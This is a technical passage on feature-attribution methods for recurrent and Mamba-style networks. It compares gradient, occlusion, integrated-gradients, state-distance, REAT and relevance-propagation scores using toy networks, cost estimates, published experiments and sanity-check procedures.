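Each input has its own term in this sum. The gradient for $x_t$ is the coefficient of $x_t$ in its term, so multiplying the gradient by $x_t$ gives the whole term. Replacing $x_t$ with zero removes only that term, so the occlusion score is the same. Biases don't affect the result, because they add the same amount whether or not $x_t$ is present. If the baseline $x'_t$ is not zero, the occlusion score equals the gradient multiplied by $x_t-x'_t$.

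In the linear case, the scores of any group of inputs also add up to the effect of removing the whole group. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of these methods has this property for every group unless the model behaves linearly. A deletion test removes inputs in the order of their scores. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) adds that, for linear models, all three methods achieve the best possible result on this test if zeros replace the removed inputs. If random noise replaces them, other methods are optimal.

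In a nonlinear network, gradient times input and occlusion differ because of the output's curvature. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) identifies gradient times input with the first-order term of a Taylor series, and occlusion with the first-order term plus all the higher-order terms that involve only that input. The higher-order terms can be large. For "wonderful" in "slow but wonderful", gradient times input was 1.42 and occlusion was 2.81.

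A trained LSTM may look nearly linear from one step to the next and still be far from linear over a whole review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearised the LSTM's update around the nearest fixed point and found an error of only about 10% per step. But the errors accumulated over many steps, and the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. Anyone still choosing a model may find that difference acceptable in exchange for scores that do not depend on which of the three methods they use.

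A network trained on a linear task can still be nonlinear. Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to subtract one number in a sequence from another. Gradient times input assigned about 98% of the total score to the two numbers, but occlusion assigned only about 25%. The researchers suspect this is because the networks had always seen two numbers in training and responded unpredictably when one was missing.

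### Network 1: a state that forgets

Let the state be a single number that halves at every step before the new input is added:

$$
h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1}+x_t .
$$

The inputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, and the logit is the final state, 1.125.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Hidden state | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.125 | |
| Gradient | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | |
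| Gradient times input | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Occlusion | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.125 |
| Omission | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Distance, not normalised | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.875 | 1.125 |

Gradient times input and occlusion give the same scores, as they always do in a linear network. The first input is halved three times by the end, so it contributes 0.125, and the last contributes 1.

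The distance scores have the same total but divide it very differently. The first input moves the state from 0 to 1, so it scores 1. The state then loses 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as the network forgets the first input, and the distance method subtracts each loss from the score of the step where it happens. The two zero inputs therefore score $-0.5$ and $-0.25$, although they add nothing to the state, and the last input scores $1-0.125 = 0.875$. Subtracting all three losses from the first input's score instead gives $1-0.5-0.25-0.125 = 0.125$, which is its gradient-times-input score and the intended result of any correction for forgetting.

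Direction does not cause this disagreement. The state has only one dimension and never passes its final value, so here the distance score equals the change in the logit at every step.

A longer gap makes the problem more obvious. With 20 zeros between the two ones, the first input contributes less than a millionth to the logit, but its distance score is still exactly 1. The last input gets almost the same distance score, although it accounts for nearly all of the logit.

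Omission gives each zero a score of −0.125 because deleting it means the first input is halved one time fewer, which raises the logit to 1.25. This score is unwanted if the zeros are only padding, but if they are quiet days in a patient's record, it correctly shows that one fewer quiet day would have raised the logit.

The omission and distance scores for the last input are equal. In any network that runs only forwards, deleting the last input makes $h_{T-1}$ the final state, so that input's omission score is $w_c\cdot\Delta_T$, the change in the logit at the last step. In this network, that change also equals the distance score.

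### Network 2: a state that saturates

Now let the state add up its inputs but stop at 1:

$$
h_t=\min(1,\;h_{t-1}+x_t).
$$

The inputs are 1, 0, 1, and the logit is again the final state.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Hidden state | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
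| Distance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs add up to 2, well above the limit, so a small change to any of them has no effect. Removing either 1 also has no effect, because the other alone brings the state to 1. Omission gives zeros for the same reason.

Integrated gradients raises both inputs together from 0 to 1. Halfway along the path they add up to 1 and the state reaches its limit. The gradient for each input is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Occlusion changes one input at a time while the other stays at 1, so it covers only the part of the function where the gradient is 0.

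The distance score gives all the credit to the first input because it brings the state to its final value before the others arrive. Swapping the two inputs equal to 1 would leave the sequence unchanged, so gradients, occlusion and integrated gradients would give the same scores. The distance score would also stay at 1, 0, 0, with full credit going to whichever of the two came first.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use almost the same example, but without recurrence, and treat the zeros as a failure of both gradients and perturbation. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, similarly objects to changing one component at a time.

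Whether the zeros are a failure depends on the question. Suppose a bank's classifier flags an account after two large transfers, either of which would have been enough. A customer who disputes the second transfer may ask whether the bank would have flagged the account without it. It would have, so occlusion is right to give that transfer a score of zero. An investigator who wants to know which transfers are suspicious needs integrated gradients, or a test that removes both transfers together. Someone who asks when the account crossed the threshold can use the distance score, which points to the first transfer, although recording the logit after every transfer would answer that more directly.

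Ancona and colleagues saw the difference between single and joint effects in a classifier of handwritten digits. They set pixels to zero in the order each method ranked them. The output at first changed faster with the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 pixels integrated gradients did better. They suggest that occlusion is better at measuring each input alone, while integrated gradients capture the effect of many inputs together.

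Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also gives 0.5, 0, 0.5 here but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network once on the actual input and once on a baseline, then replaces the slope at each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the last step of Network 2, the input to the minimum rises from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of 0.5 instead of 0. It is less suitable for an LSTM, whose gates multiply one quantity by another. Ancona and colleagues found that it failed to produce meaningful results in recurrent networks with such gates, because its scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

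### Network 3: a coordinate that the classifier ignores

The third network has two coordinates and forgets nothing:

$$
h_t = h_{t-1}+x_t .
$$

"Hotel" adds $(3,0)$ to the state and "good" adds $(0,1)$. The logit is the second coordinate, so the first, which might store the topic of the review, has no effect on the sentiment. After "hotel good", the final state is $(3,1)$ and the logit is 1. Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients all attribute 0 to "hotel" and 1 to "good".

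The distance to the final state starts at $\sqrt{10}=3.162$ and falls to 1 after "hotel". Dividing each drop in distance by 3.162 gives scores of 0.684 for "hotel" and 0.316 for "good". The irrelevant word, "hotel", gets more than two-thirds of the total because it moves the state further.

Word order changes these scores too. In "good hotel", "good" gets 0.051 and "hotel" 0.949, although the final state and the contributions are the same as before.

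If we shrink the first coordinate to a third of its size, "hotel" adds $(1,0)$. The classifier ignores this coordinate, so its output stays the same for every review. But the final state is now $(1,1)$, and the distance scores for "hotel good" become 0.293 and 0.707, which reverses the ranking.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* requires attribution methods to give the same scores for any two networks that produce the same output for every input, a property it calls implementation invariance. Gradients and integrated gradients satisfy this because they depend only on how the output varies with the input. Occlusion and omission satisfy it too, since they only compare outputs. The distance score does not, as the two versions of Network 3 show.

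The two networks process the review in the same way but in different units, so a score about the internal process should not differ between them. A difference would be defensible if they really processed the review differently. Even someone who only wants to know when the state settled would not want the answer to depend on whether the topic coordinate runs to 3 or to 1.

An LSTM's hidden state stays between −1 and 1, so the analyst usually can't rescale a coordinate without changing the network's behaviour. But the analyst can always copy a hidden unit, along with its gates, and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. The outputs stay the same, but the unit's movement counts twice in the hidden-state distance.

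Network 3 also shows why an effect on the state does not imply an effect on the decision. "Hotel" changes $h_1$, and the logit depends on $h_1$, but the logit doesn't depend on "hotel". In Mueller's example of this kind of gap, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck and ducking saves the hiker's life, yet nobody would say that the boulder saved it. Mueller suggests that the first variable would affect the last if the middle variable were an entire vector through which all the information had to pass. The hidden state is such a vector, but "hotel" still has no effect on the logit. The conditions that Mueller cites also require the first variable to be able to give the middle one every possible value, and no single word can do that.

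### How common is the third problem?

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found an extreme form of this in networks trained to produce a rotating signal. They tried to reconstruct the output from the two directions in which the state varied most. This worked almost perfectly for a network that started training with small output weights ($R^2=0.99$) but failed almost completely for one that started with large output weights ($R^2=0.005$), although both had learned the task. The second network needed eight directions for a good reconstruction, even though five accounted for 90% of the variation in its state.

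The same pattern appeared across five tasks from neuroscience. Networks with large output weights also varied more from one training run to another, so their distance scores would probably vary too. These results show that training alone doesn't prevent the problem, but not that text classifiers have it.

Text classifiers seem closer to the favourable case. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained networks to sort news articles into three classes. The states filled a rough triangle whose corners lined up with the output weights. Most words hardly moved the state within the triangle, but words such as "football" pushed it towards the sports corner. A word like "hotel" in Network 3 would therefore be unusual.

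But even perfect alignment between words and output weights is not enough with three classes. Suppose each class has output weights of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, and each word moves the state by the weights of its own class. A text contains two sports words and then a finance word, and the classifier labels it sports. The words contribute 1, 1 and −0.5 to the sports logit. The unnormalised distance scores are 0.73, 0 and 1, so the finance word ranks first even though it lowers the sports logit. This happens because the final state lies between the directions of the sports and finance weights, and the finance word moves the state there.

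The first-order relation suggests checking, at each step, the cosine of the angle between $u_t$ and the class's output weights, or the difference between the two sets of weights if there are only two classes. If the cosine stays near 1 or −1, the distance score mostly measures movement that affects the class score, and if it stays near 0, the distance score mostly measures other movement. At the start of "hotel good" the cosine is 0.32, compared with 0.91 for "slow but wonderful". This check does not measure forgetting, since in Network 1 the state can move only along the output direction.

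### What each score costs

The number of recurrent steps is a convenient unit of cost, because the matrix multiplications in each step account for most of the computation. For a review of 200 words:

| Score | Recurrent steps | Growth with length $T$ | Steps in sequence with full batching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 200 | $T$ | 200 |
| Gradient norm or gradient times input | about 400 | $2T$ | 400 |
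| Occlusion, running every sequence in full | about 40,000 | $T^2$ | 200 |
| Occlusion, reusing unchanged states | 20,100 | $T(T+1)/2$ | 200 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 points | about 20,000 | $100T$ | 400 |

The backward pass for gradient scores takes about as much computation as the forward pass, as long as the software does not also compute gradients for the network's weights. Computing those would add roughly another 200 steps of work, and the setting that controls this is easy to overlook.

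If occlusion reuses the states before word $t$, the new run for that word takes only $200-t+1$ steps. Over all 200 words, this adds up to 20,100 steps, about half as many as without reuse. Reuse also saves about half the steps in a bidirectional network with one layer, because the forward pass can reuse the states before the word and the backward pass can reuse those after it. With more layers, most of this saving disappears because the first layer passes changed inputs to the second at every position.

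The number of steps in integrated gradients grows in proportion to the length of the review, while the number in occlusion grows with the square of the length. With 50 points, integrated gradients take 2,000 steps for 20 words and 100,000 for 1,000 words, while occlusion takes 210 and 500,500. The two methods take the same number of steps at 199 words, or at 1,199 words if the network needs 300 points.

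The comparison changes when each time step contains several measurements and the analyst wants a score for each. With 30 sensors and 200 time steps, occlusion requires computing 603,000 network steps, even if it reuses earlier states. A single backward pass still gives the gradients for all 6,000 readings. The distance score cannot separate the sensors because it gives only one number per time step.

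Batching reduces the running time but not the amount of computation. A computer has to process the steps of one run in order, but it can process many runs in parallel. It can therefore run the occlusions for all 200 words as one batch and finish in 200 consecutive steps, each updating many states at once. To reuse earlier states as well, it can add one run to the batch at each step, starting from the state that the original review has just reached. The points on an integrated-gradients path are also independent, so they can run as one batch.

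Memory is rarely a problem at this size. For an LSTM with 128 hidden units and 32-bit numbers, the 200 states for the distance score take about 0.1 megabytes. A backward pass also needs the gates and cell states, which brings the total to about 0.6 megabytes. Running 50 points of integrated gradients in one batch raises this to about 31 megabytes. Batched occlusion needs no backward pass and can discard old states, so it only has to store the current ones, which take about 0.2 megabytes. If memory runs short, the analyst can use smaller batches, though the run will take longer.

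## Correcting state-based scores for the class and for forgetting

The distance score ignores both the class and forgetting. To bring in the class, the analyst can multiply each state increment by the output weights of class $c$, which gives the class-weighted increment,

$$
a_t = w_c\cdot(h_t-h_{t-1}).
$$

If the network starts from a zero state and the output layer has no bias, these scores add up to the logit, because every state except the last cancels. A bias would only add the same constant to every review's logit.

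For "slow but wonderful", with the difference between the two logits as the target, the scores are −1.99, 1.03 and 3.29. Hidden-state movement that doesn't change this difference no longer counts. Yet "but" still gets 1.03, although it has no effect on the probability, because the network forgot half of "slow" at that step. This moved the tone component from −0.66 to −0.32, and the resulting increase in the logit difference is counted as the score for "but".

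*LISA* (Gupta and Schütze, 2018) plots a closely related score, the class probability after each successive word. Its network identifies the relation between two marked nouns. For "demolition was the cause of terror", the probability of a cause-effect relation rose only from 0.35 to 0.39 at "cause", then to 0.77 at "of". The network received each word together with its neighbours, so its input at "of" already included the marker that opens the second noun. A jump in this curve shows when the evidence became sufficient, but not which earlier words made the jump possible or how much of an early rise survives to the end.

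### Discounting what the network forgets

Du and colleagues use the class-weighted increment as a simplified baseline, NaiveREAT, and correct it for forgetting in a method called REAT. They assume that each step keeps part of the old state and adds new content $n_t$:

$$
h_t = \alpha_t\odot h_{t-1}+n_t .
$$

The vector $\alpha_t$ contains the retention factors, one number between 0 and 1 for each component of the state. Substituting the equation into itself, from the last step back to the first, gives

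$$
h_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T} n_t\odot\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}\alpha_k .
$$

Each word now has its own term, which every later step has already reduced. Since $n_t = h_t-\alpha_t\odot h_{t-1}$, the analyst needs only the hidden states and the retention factors to compute the word's score:

$$
r_t = w_c\cdot(\rho_t\odot n_t),\qquad \rho_t=\alpha_{t+1}\odot\alpha_{t+2}\odot\cdots\odot\alpha_T .
$$

The vector $\rho_t$ is the fraction of the new content that survives to the end. Nothing follows the last word, so for that word it is 1. In the forgetting network, where the state halves at every step and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, every retention factor is 0.5:

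| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-weighted increment | 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| New content | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Fraction that survives | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Corrected score | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.125 |

The corrected scores equal both the gradient-times-input scores and the occlusion scores, as they should in a linear network. Computing them requires one forward pass and a running product.

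The sum of the scores can't be used to check the retention factors, because the terms cancel for any $\alpha$. Setting every factor to 1 gives the uncorrected increments, and setting every factor to 0 assigns the whole logit to the last word, but both sets of scores sum exactly to the logit.

Du and colleagues also score phrases. The same cancellation makes a phrase's REAT score exactly the sum of its words' scores, so although the phrase score is easier to read, it adds no information about how the words interact. Du and colleagues argue that phrase scores capture combinations such as "not dislike" that word scores miss, but the score for "dislike" already includes the effect of "not", because the network computed that word's new content with "not" in its state.

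### Retention in GRUs and LSTMs

A GRU's update has exactly the assumed form, with the update gate $u_t$ as the retention factor and $(1-u_t)\odot g_t$ as the new content. However, the candidate $g_t$ depends on the old state as well as the current word, so a GRU can carry information about an early word forward through the candidate, and REAT then credits that information to the later word. A plain tanh network carries all earlier information forward this way, so it has no retention factor to use.

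For an LSTM, Du and colleagues approximate the cell state as $c_t\approx h_t/o_t$, which treats tanh as if it changed nothing. The retention factor becomes $f_t\odot o_t/o_{t-1}$. It can exceed 1 when the output gate opens, and the division looks dangerous when the gate is nearly closed. Multiplying the factors out removes both oddities, since all the output gates except the last cancel:

$$
r_t = w_c\cdot\Big[o_T\odot\big(\tanh(c_t)-f_t\odot\tanh(c_{t-1})\big)\odot\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}f_k\Big].
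$$

The approximation now lies entirely in applying the forget gates outside the tanh, when the LSTM applies them inside. Murdoch and Szlam, in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, had already put them inside. They write the final cell state as a sum of what each word added, reduced by the later forget gates, and score a word by the change it makes to the output as the sum grows. In the notation used here, that is

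$$
m_t = w_c\cdot\Big[o_T\odot\Big(\tanh\big(c_t\odot\textstyle\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}f_k\big)-\tanh\big(c_{t-1}\odot\prod_{k=t}^{T}f_k\big)\Big)\Big].
$$

Suppose one cell component reaches 3 at the first word. The second word adds nothing, and the forget gate is 0.5, so the cell ends at 1.5. With an open output gate and a weight of 1, the logit is tanh(1.5), or 0.91. Murdoch and Szlam's cell-based formula assigns all 0.91 to the first word. REAT assigns 0.50 to the first word and the remaining 0.41 to the second, even though the second added nothing. The two methods nearly agree when cell values are small, but the cell-based formula is better for a component that counts or stores strongly, and it takes no more computation.

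Both versions wrongly make a word's score depend on word order, even when the network forgets nothing. If two words each add 2 to the cell, whichever comes first scores 0.96 and the other scores 0.04, because the first has used up most of the range of tanh.

In a bidirectional network, the analyst decomposes each pass separately and adds a word's two scores. Both are in units of the logit, so the analyst doesn't have to decide how to weight the passes, as with the distance score. Stacked layers are harder because the top layer's input at step $t$ is a hidden state from the layer below, which already mixes in earlier words. These formulas therefore divide credit among positions, not strictly among words.

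### How much the correction helps

Du and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on uncorrected state scores. They took 142 texts from a film-review collection, each with two sentences joined by "but", deleted the sentence with the higher score and recorded the average fall in the probability of the predicted class:

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
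| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |
| Class-weighted increment | 0.213 | 0.207 | 0.114 |
| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Every method except the two state-based ones got its sentence scores by adding up word scores.

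Correcting for forgetting clearly helps here. Du and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected increments credit the first sentence for information the network later discarded. This error would distort the scores most in a review built around "but". On the GRU and the LSTM, the uncorrected score did worse than even the gradient norm.

REAT's lead over gradient times input is much less certain. Each method chooses between two sentences per review, so two methods' scores differ only on reviews where they choose differently, and each such review can change the total by at most 1. The gap of 0.010 on the GRU could therefore come from two reviews. The gap of 0.119 on the LSTM requires at least 17 such reviews, so it is harder to explain by chance.

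Their other test asks whether a positive word scores higher than a negative word in the same text, measured towards the positive class. It uses 78 film reviews and 99 Yelp reviews, and the figures are percentages of texts with the expected order:

| Texts and network | Gradient norm | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | LIME | Class-weighted increment | REAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
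| Film, GRU | 41.0 | 44.9 | 84.6 | 73.1 | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| Film, LSTM | 42.3 | 52.6 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 87.2 | 89.7 |
| Film, bidirectional GRU | 26.9 | 42.3 | 85.9 | 73.1 | 92.3 | 88.5 |
| Yelp, GRU | 57.6 | 58.6 | 84.8 | 74.7 | 55.6 | 87.9 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 44.4 | 42.4 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Yelp, bidirectional GRU | 38.4 | 33.3 | 90.9 | 80.8 | 86.9 | 92.9 |

This measures plausibility, and the gradient norm was bound to do badly because it has no sign. Integrated gradients scores so close to chance that the implementation may also have dropped its sign, in which case neither table tests that method fairly. The uncorrected increment is erratic. It beats REAT by three texts on the bidirectional network for film reviews, but falls to 55.6% on the Yelp GRU, where REAT reaches 87.9%.

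These experiments bear on the distance score only indirectly, because the class-weighted increment is a relative of it, not the same score.

Murdoch and Szlam tested their scores by using them to build a rule-based classifier. They searched the training texts for phrases that consistently contributed to one class and ranked them. The classifier returns the class of the highest-ranked phrase it finds. On Yelp, rules from the corrected cell scores reached 86.5% accuracy, compared with 81.2% without the forget-gate correction, 65.0% with gradient norms and 95.3% for the LSTM itself. On shorter film-review sentences, the correction didn't help (76.2% with it, 77.4% without). This difference makes sense because a long review gives the network more time to forget. Because the test uses phrase scores averaged over many texts, it is only weak evidence of how well the scores explain any one prediction.

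REAT has also helped find errors. An LSTM assigned a 99.97% probability to "negative" for a sentence that called an actor "talented and terribly charismatic". REAT scored "terribly" highest, and Du and colleagues found that the word counted against the positive class throughout the data, much as "terrible" did.

### Words that act on the gates

All these corrections treat the gate values as fixed, so a word gets no credit for changing the outcome by opening or closing a gate. For example, suppose the state has one component, which is also the logit, and "terrible" moves it to −2. "However" adds nothing to the state, but it closes the forget gate completely, which resets the state to 0. "Good" then adds 1.

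| | terrible | however | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-weighted increment | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| REAT | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Replacing "however" with a neutral word that does not change the state lowers the logit from 1 to −1 and changes the label. REAT gives "however" a score of zero, while the uncorrected increment gives it the right score.

The correction is therefore not always an improvement. In the forgetting network, the state halves whatever the input is, so those steps deserve no credit, but here the word itself caused the forgetting. REAT removes both kinds of change from the scores, while the increment keeps both. When a retention factor drops sharply at one word, the analyst should compare the two scores and occlude that word. Words like "not" raise the same problem. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that they change how a GRU processes the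 next several words, so part of their effect appears only in the new content of those later words.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also starts from the logit, but divides it among the inputs by working back through every operation in the network. The amount that reaches each unit is its relevance. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) describes the principle behind the method as conservation, meaning that the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer.

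LRP divides relevance among the terms of a weighted sum in proportion to their size. Where a gate multiplies a signal, the usual rule for LSTMs gives all the relevance to the signal. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) credits Arras and colleagues (2017) with adapting LRP to these products.

The cell update adds two terms, $f_t\odot c_{t-1}$ and $i_t\odot g_t$. If a cell component has relevance $R(c_t)$, the old content receives

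$$
R(c_{t-1})=\frac{f_t\,c_{t-1}}{c_t}\,R(c_t),
$$

and the new content receives the rest. Chaining this rule along the cell from the last step gives the content added at step $t$

$$
\frac{e_t}{c_T}\,R(c_T),\qquad e_t=i_t\,g_t\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}f_k .
$$

The $e_t$ are the same discounted contributions that Murdoch and Szlam use, but LRP divides the final value in proportion to them, regardless of order. Two words that each add 2 to the cell get 0.50 each instead of 0.96 and 0.04. LRP then continues through the candidate $g_t$ and sends part of the relevance to $h_{t-1}$, so an early word can receive credit through a route that REAT cuts off. LRP also passes through stacked layers without special treatment.

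Dividing by the sum of the contributions can produce very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. If they are 5 and −4.9, their sum is 0.1, and their shares are 50 and −49 times the relevance. Adding a small constant to the denominator limits this but loses some relevance, and biases absorb some as well. The gates receive no relevance, so "however" still scores zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show how to compute such scores with ordinary software. The analyst marks chosen factors as constants, so that no derivative passes through them, and then takes gradient times input on the modified network. For an LSTM, this means holding the gates constant and rewriting $\tanh(a)$ as $a$ times the constant $\tanh(a)/a$.

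### Models with explicit retention factors

State-space models such as Mamba fit this kind of decomposition better than GRUs and LSTMs do. The recurrent part of a Mamba layer computes

$$
h_t=\bar A_t h_{t-1}+\bar B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t ,
$$

where the layer sets $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input. The retention factor $\bar A_t$ is explicit, no tanh intervenes, and the new content $\bar B_t x_t$ doesn't depend on the old state. Once the analyst fixes the three parameters, the output is linear in the inputs, and the contribution of input $s$ to output $t$ is exactly

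$$
C_t\Big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t}\bar A_k\Big)\bar B_s x_s .
$$

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, arrange these coefficients in a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, and treat it as implicit attention. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the matrix to cover the gates, short convolutions and normalisation around the recurrence. The full matrices grow with the square of the sequence length. Trędowicz and colleagues calculate that the matrices for a 16-frame video, with 3,137 tokens, would need 56 gigabytes for one block of their model and 1.3 terabytes for the whole model. A classifier that uses only one position needs only one row, which is the same as the REAT decomposition.

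The scores are exact only within a single layer. Real models have dozens of layers, each with an additional gate on its output, and current methods differ in how they carry the scores through them. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) finds only a limited number of thorough studies of explanation methods for Mamba.

MambaLRP holds $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ constant and propagates relevance through everything else. The output gate and the signal it multiplies both depend on the layer's input, so gradient times input counts their product twice. Similarly, it gives 18 for $x^2$ at $x=3$, where the output is 9. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues correct this by treating half of the product as constant.

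The MambaLRP paper tested the method by removing inputs in order of relevance. The score is the area under the logit curve when the least relevant inputs are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first, so higher is better. On film reviews, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model, MambaLRP scored 1.248, integrated gradients 0.216 and gradient times input −0.106. In a separate test, restoring the derivatives through the recurrent parameters lowered MambaLRP's score from 1.978 to 0.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 0.144 on images. Ignoring the gates' derivatives evidently works better than multiplying them by the input, but this doesn't prove that the gates are unimportant, because the alternative tested here also breaks conservation.

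READ applies the exact decomposition to VideoMamba, a video classifier whose backward scan ends at the position that the output layer uses. READ needs no backward pass and can process one block at a time, so it uses only 0.06 gigabytes of extra memory, compared with 7.01 for a fast version of MambaLRP. Across blocks, READ is only a first-order estimate. It also keeps only 96 channels per block and reduces scores where blocks disagree, so the final map is not an exact decomposition.

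Trędowicz and colleagues compare MambaLRP and READ on three video collections, ranking whole frames, patches within frames, or both together. MambaLRP did better in seven of the nine comparisons. READ did better in the other two, both on whole frames, by 0.298 to 0.253 and by 0.144 to 0.139. READ's scores also depend less on position. On clips of pure noise, MambaLRP's frame scores fell steadily with distance from the end of the scan (a correlation of −0.72 with frame number on one collection), while READ's did not (0.07). MambaLRP still ranked real frames better on that collection, by 0.184 to 0.154. Trędowicz and colleagues regard the preference for frames near the end of the scan as a bias, but some of it may be accurate, because those inputs have had less time to fade.

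### Giving the gates a share

One of READ's control experiments shows how much attribution might miss when it treats gates as fixed. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one clip through the network with gate values frozen from another. Freezing only the output gate transferred the other clip's predicted class in 88% of pairs on one collection and 92% on another, with 40 pairs in each. They find this reassuring, since READ multiplies by the output gate. But READ doesn't trace which frames set the gate, so a frame that decided the class that way gets no credit for it. Freezing the recurrent parameters instead transferred the class in at most 2% of pairs, but the outputs no longer resembled those of the original clip either, so this result doesn't show that the recurrent parameters are unimportant.

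Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, do give the gates a share. They run the image classifier VMamba on the real input and on a reference, then divide the difference between the two logits. For a product $y=ab$, with reference values $a^0$ and $b^0$ and changes $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$, the factors receive

$$
R_a=b^0\Delta a+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b,\qquad R_b=a^0\Delta b+\tfrac12\Delta a\,\Delta b .
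$$

Each factor gets the effect of its own change and half of the joint effect. In the "however" example, if the reference state is 0 and the reference gate is fully open, the product of gate and old state is 0 in both runs. But the rule now assigns −1 to "terrible" and 1 to "however", and "good" keeps its 1. The scores still add up to the logit, and they now include the word that closed the gate.

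On 1,000 held-out images, using the same measure as the MambaLRP paper but a different model, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 and MambaLRP 3.88 when the mean colour replaced the removed pixels. On a larger VMamba, they scored 3.81 and 3.72. With blurred replacements, Kakati and Puhan could claim only that MambaLIFT was not meaningfully worse. MambaLIFT took 3 to 9 seconds per image on the smaller model, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP, partly because it used higher numerical precision. The gain is small and depends on the replacement, so it hardly justifies the extra computing time unless the analyst particularly wants to know about the gates.

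Even then, the gates' share is hard to interpret. Kakati and Puhan replaced individual mechanisms with their reference values and compared the change in the logit with the relevance their method had assigned. With noise as the reference, the rank correlation was 0.29 for the content entering the state, but −0.09 for the input-dependent parameters and −0.11 for the state's memory. Overall, their method assigned memory 30% of the logit difference, yet removing memory raised the logit on average. Replacing a word and rerunning the network is a more informative way to investigate whether the word acted through a gate.

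## Testing the scores on a classifier

Nobody can look up the correct attribution scores for a trained network. Tests therefore compare the scores with something the analyst does know, such as where a planted cue is or how the prediction changes when words disappear. Each kind of test suits some methods better than others, so one is not enough. A reasonable procedure for a classifier already in use, with the cheapest steps first, is:

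1. Score the same few hundred sequences with every method, for the same target, and add random and position-based scores as controls.
2. Replace the trained weights with random ones, recompute the scores and check that they change.
3. Delete inputs in order of their scores, from the highest down and from the lowest up, using at least two replacements.
4. Plant a cue in the training data, train a copy of the network and check which methods find the cue.
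5. Repeat the tests on about five networks trained from different random seeds.

Most of the evidence on recurrent networks was published between 2018 and 2021. The GRU experiments in TIMING (2025) are the main recent addition, and some other recent results come from different kinds of network.

### Random scores and other controls

To interpret a success rate, the analyst needs to know how often a random ranking would succeed. In one test on Yelp reviews, described below, randomly chosen words counted as correct about 70% of the time. *NVExplain* (2026), which explains forecasts, includes this comparison in its measure. A forecast passes only if replacing the top-ranked time steps changes it by a minimum amount, and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked steps does. Random rankings still passed for 7% to 17% of forecasts, and attention weights did worse than random rankings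 on two of the four datasets.

Recurrent networks need a second control because many scores tend to be higher near the end of the sequence. The simplest such control always picks the last word. If a method does no better than this control, it may be detecting position instead of evidence.

A common test checks whether the scores add up to the change in the output. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with the completeness property pass it automatically. Class-weighted increments and REAT also pass automatically, so the test is useless for all of these methods.

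### Randomising the weights

Attribution scores should depend on what the network learned. Arras and colleagues credit Adebayo and colleagues (2018) with a check that randomises the weights or the data to see whether the explanations change. For each sequence, the analyst can compute the rank correlation between scores from the trained network and scores from one with random weights. A correlation near 1 means that the scores reflect the input and the architecture rather than what the network learned, even if they look sensible.

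A moderate correlation is harder to interpret. An untrained recurrent network also forgets early inputs, so both sets of scores may be larger near the end of the sequence. The analyst can remove this shared trend by subtracting the average score at each distance from the end before computing the correlation. Gradient times input also tends to grow with the length of the word vector, so the two rankings may agree for that reason alone if the vectors keep their trained values.

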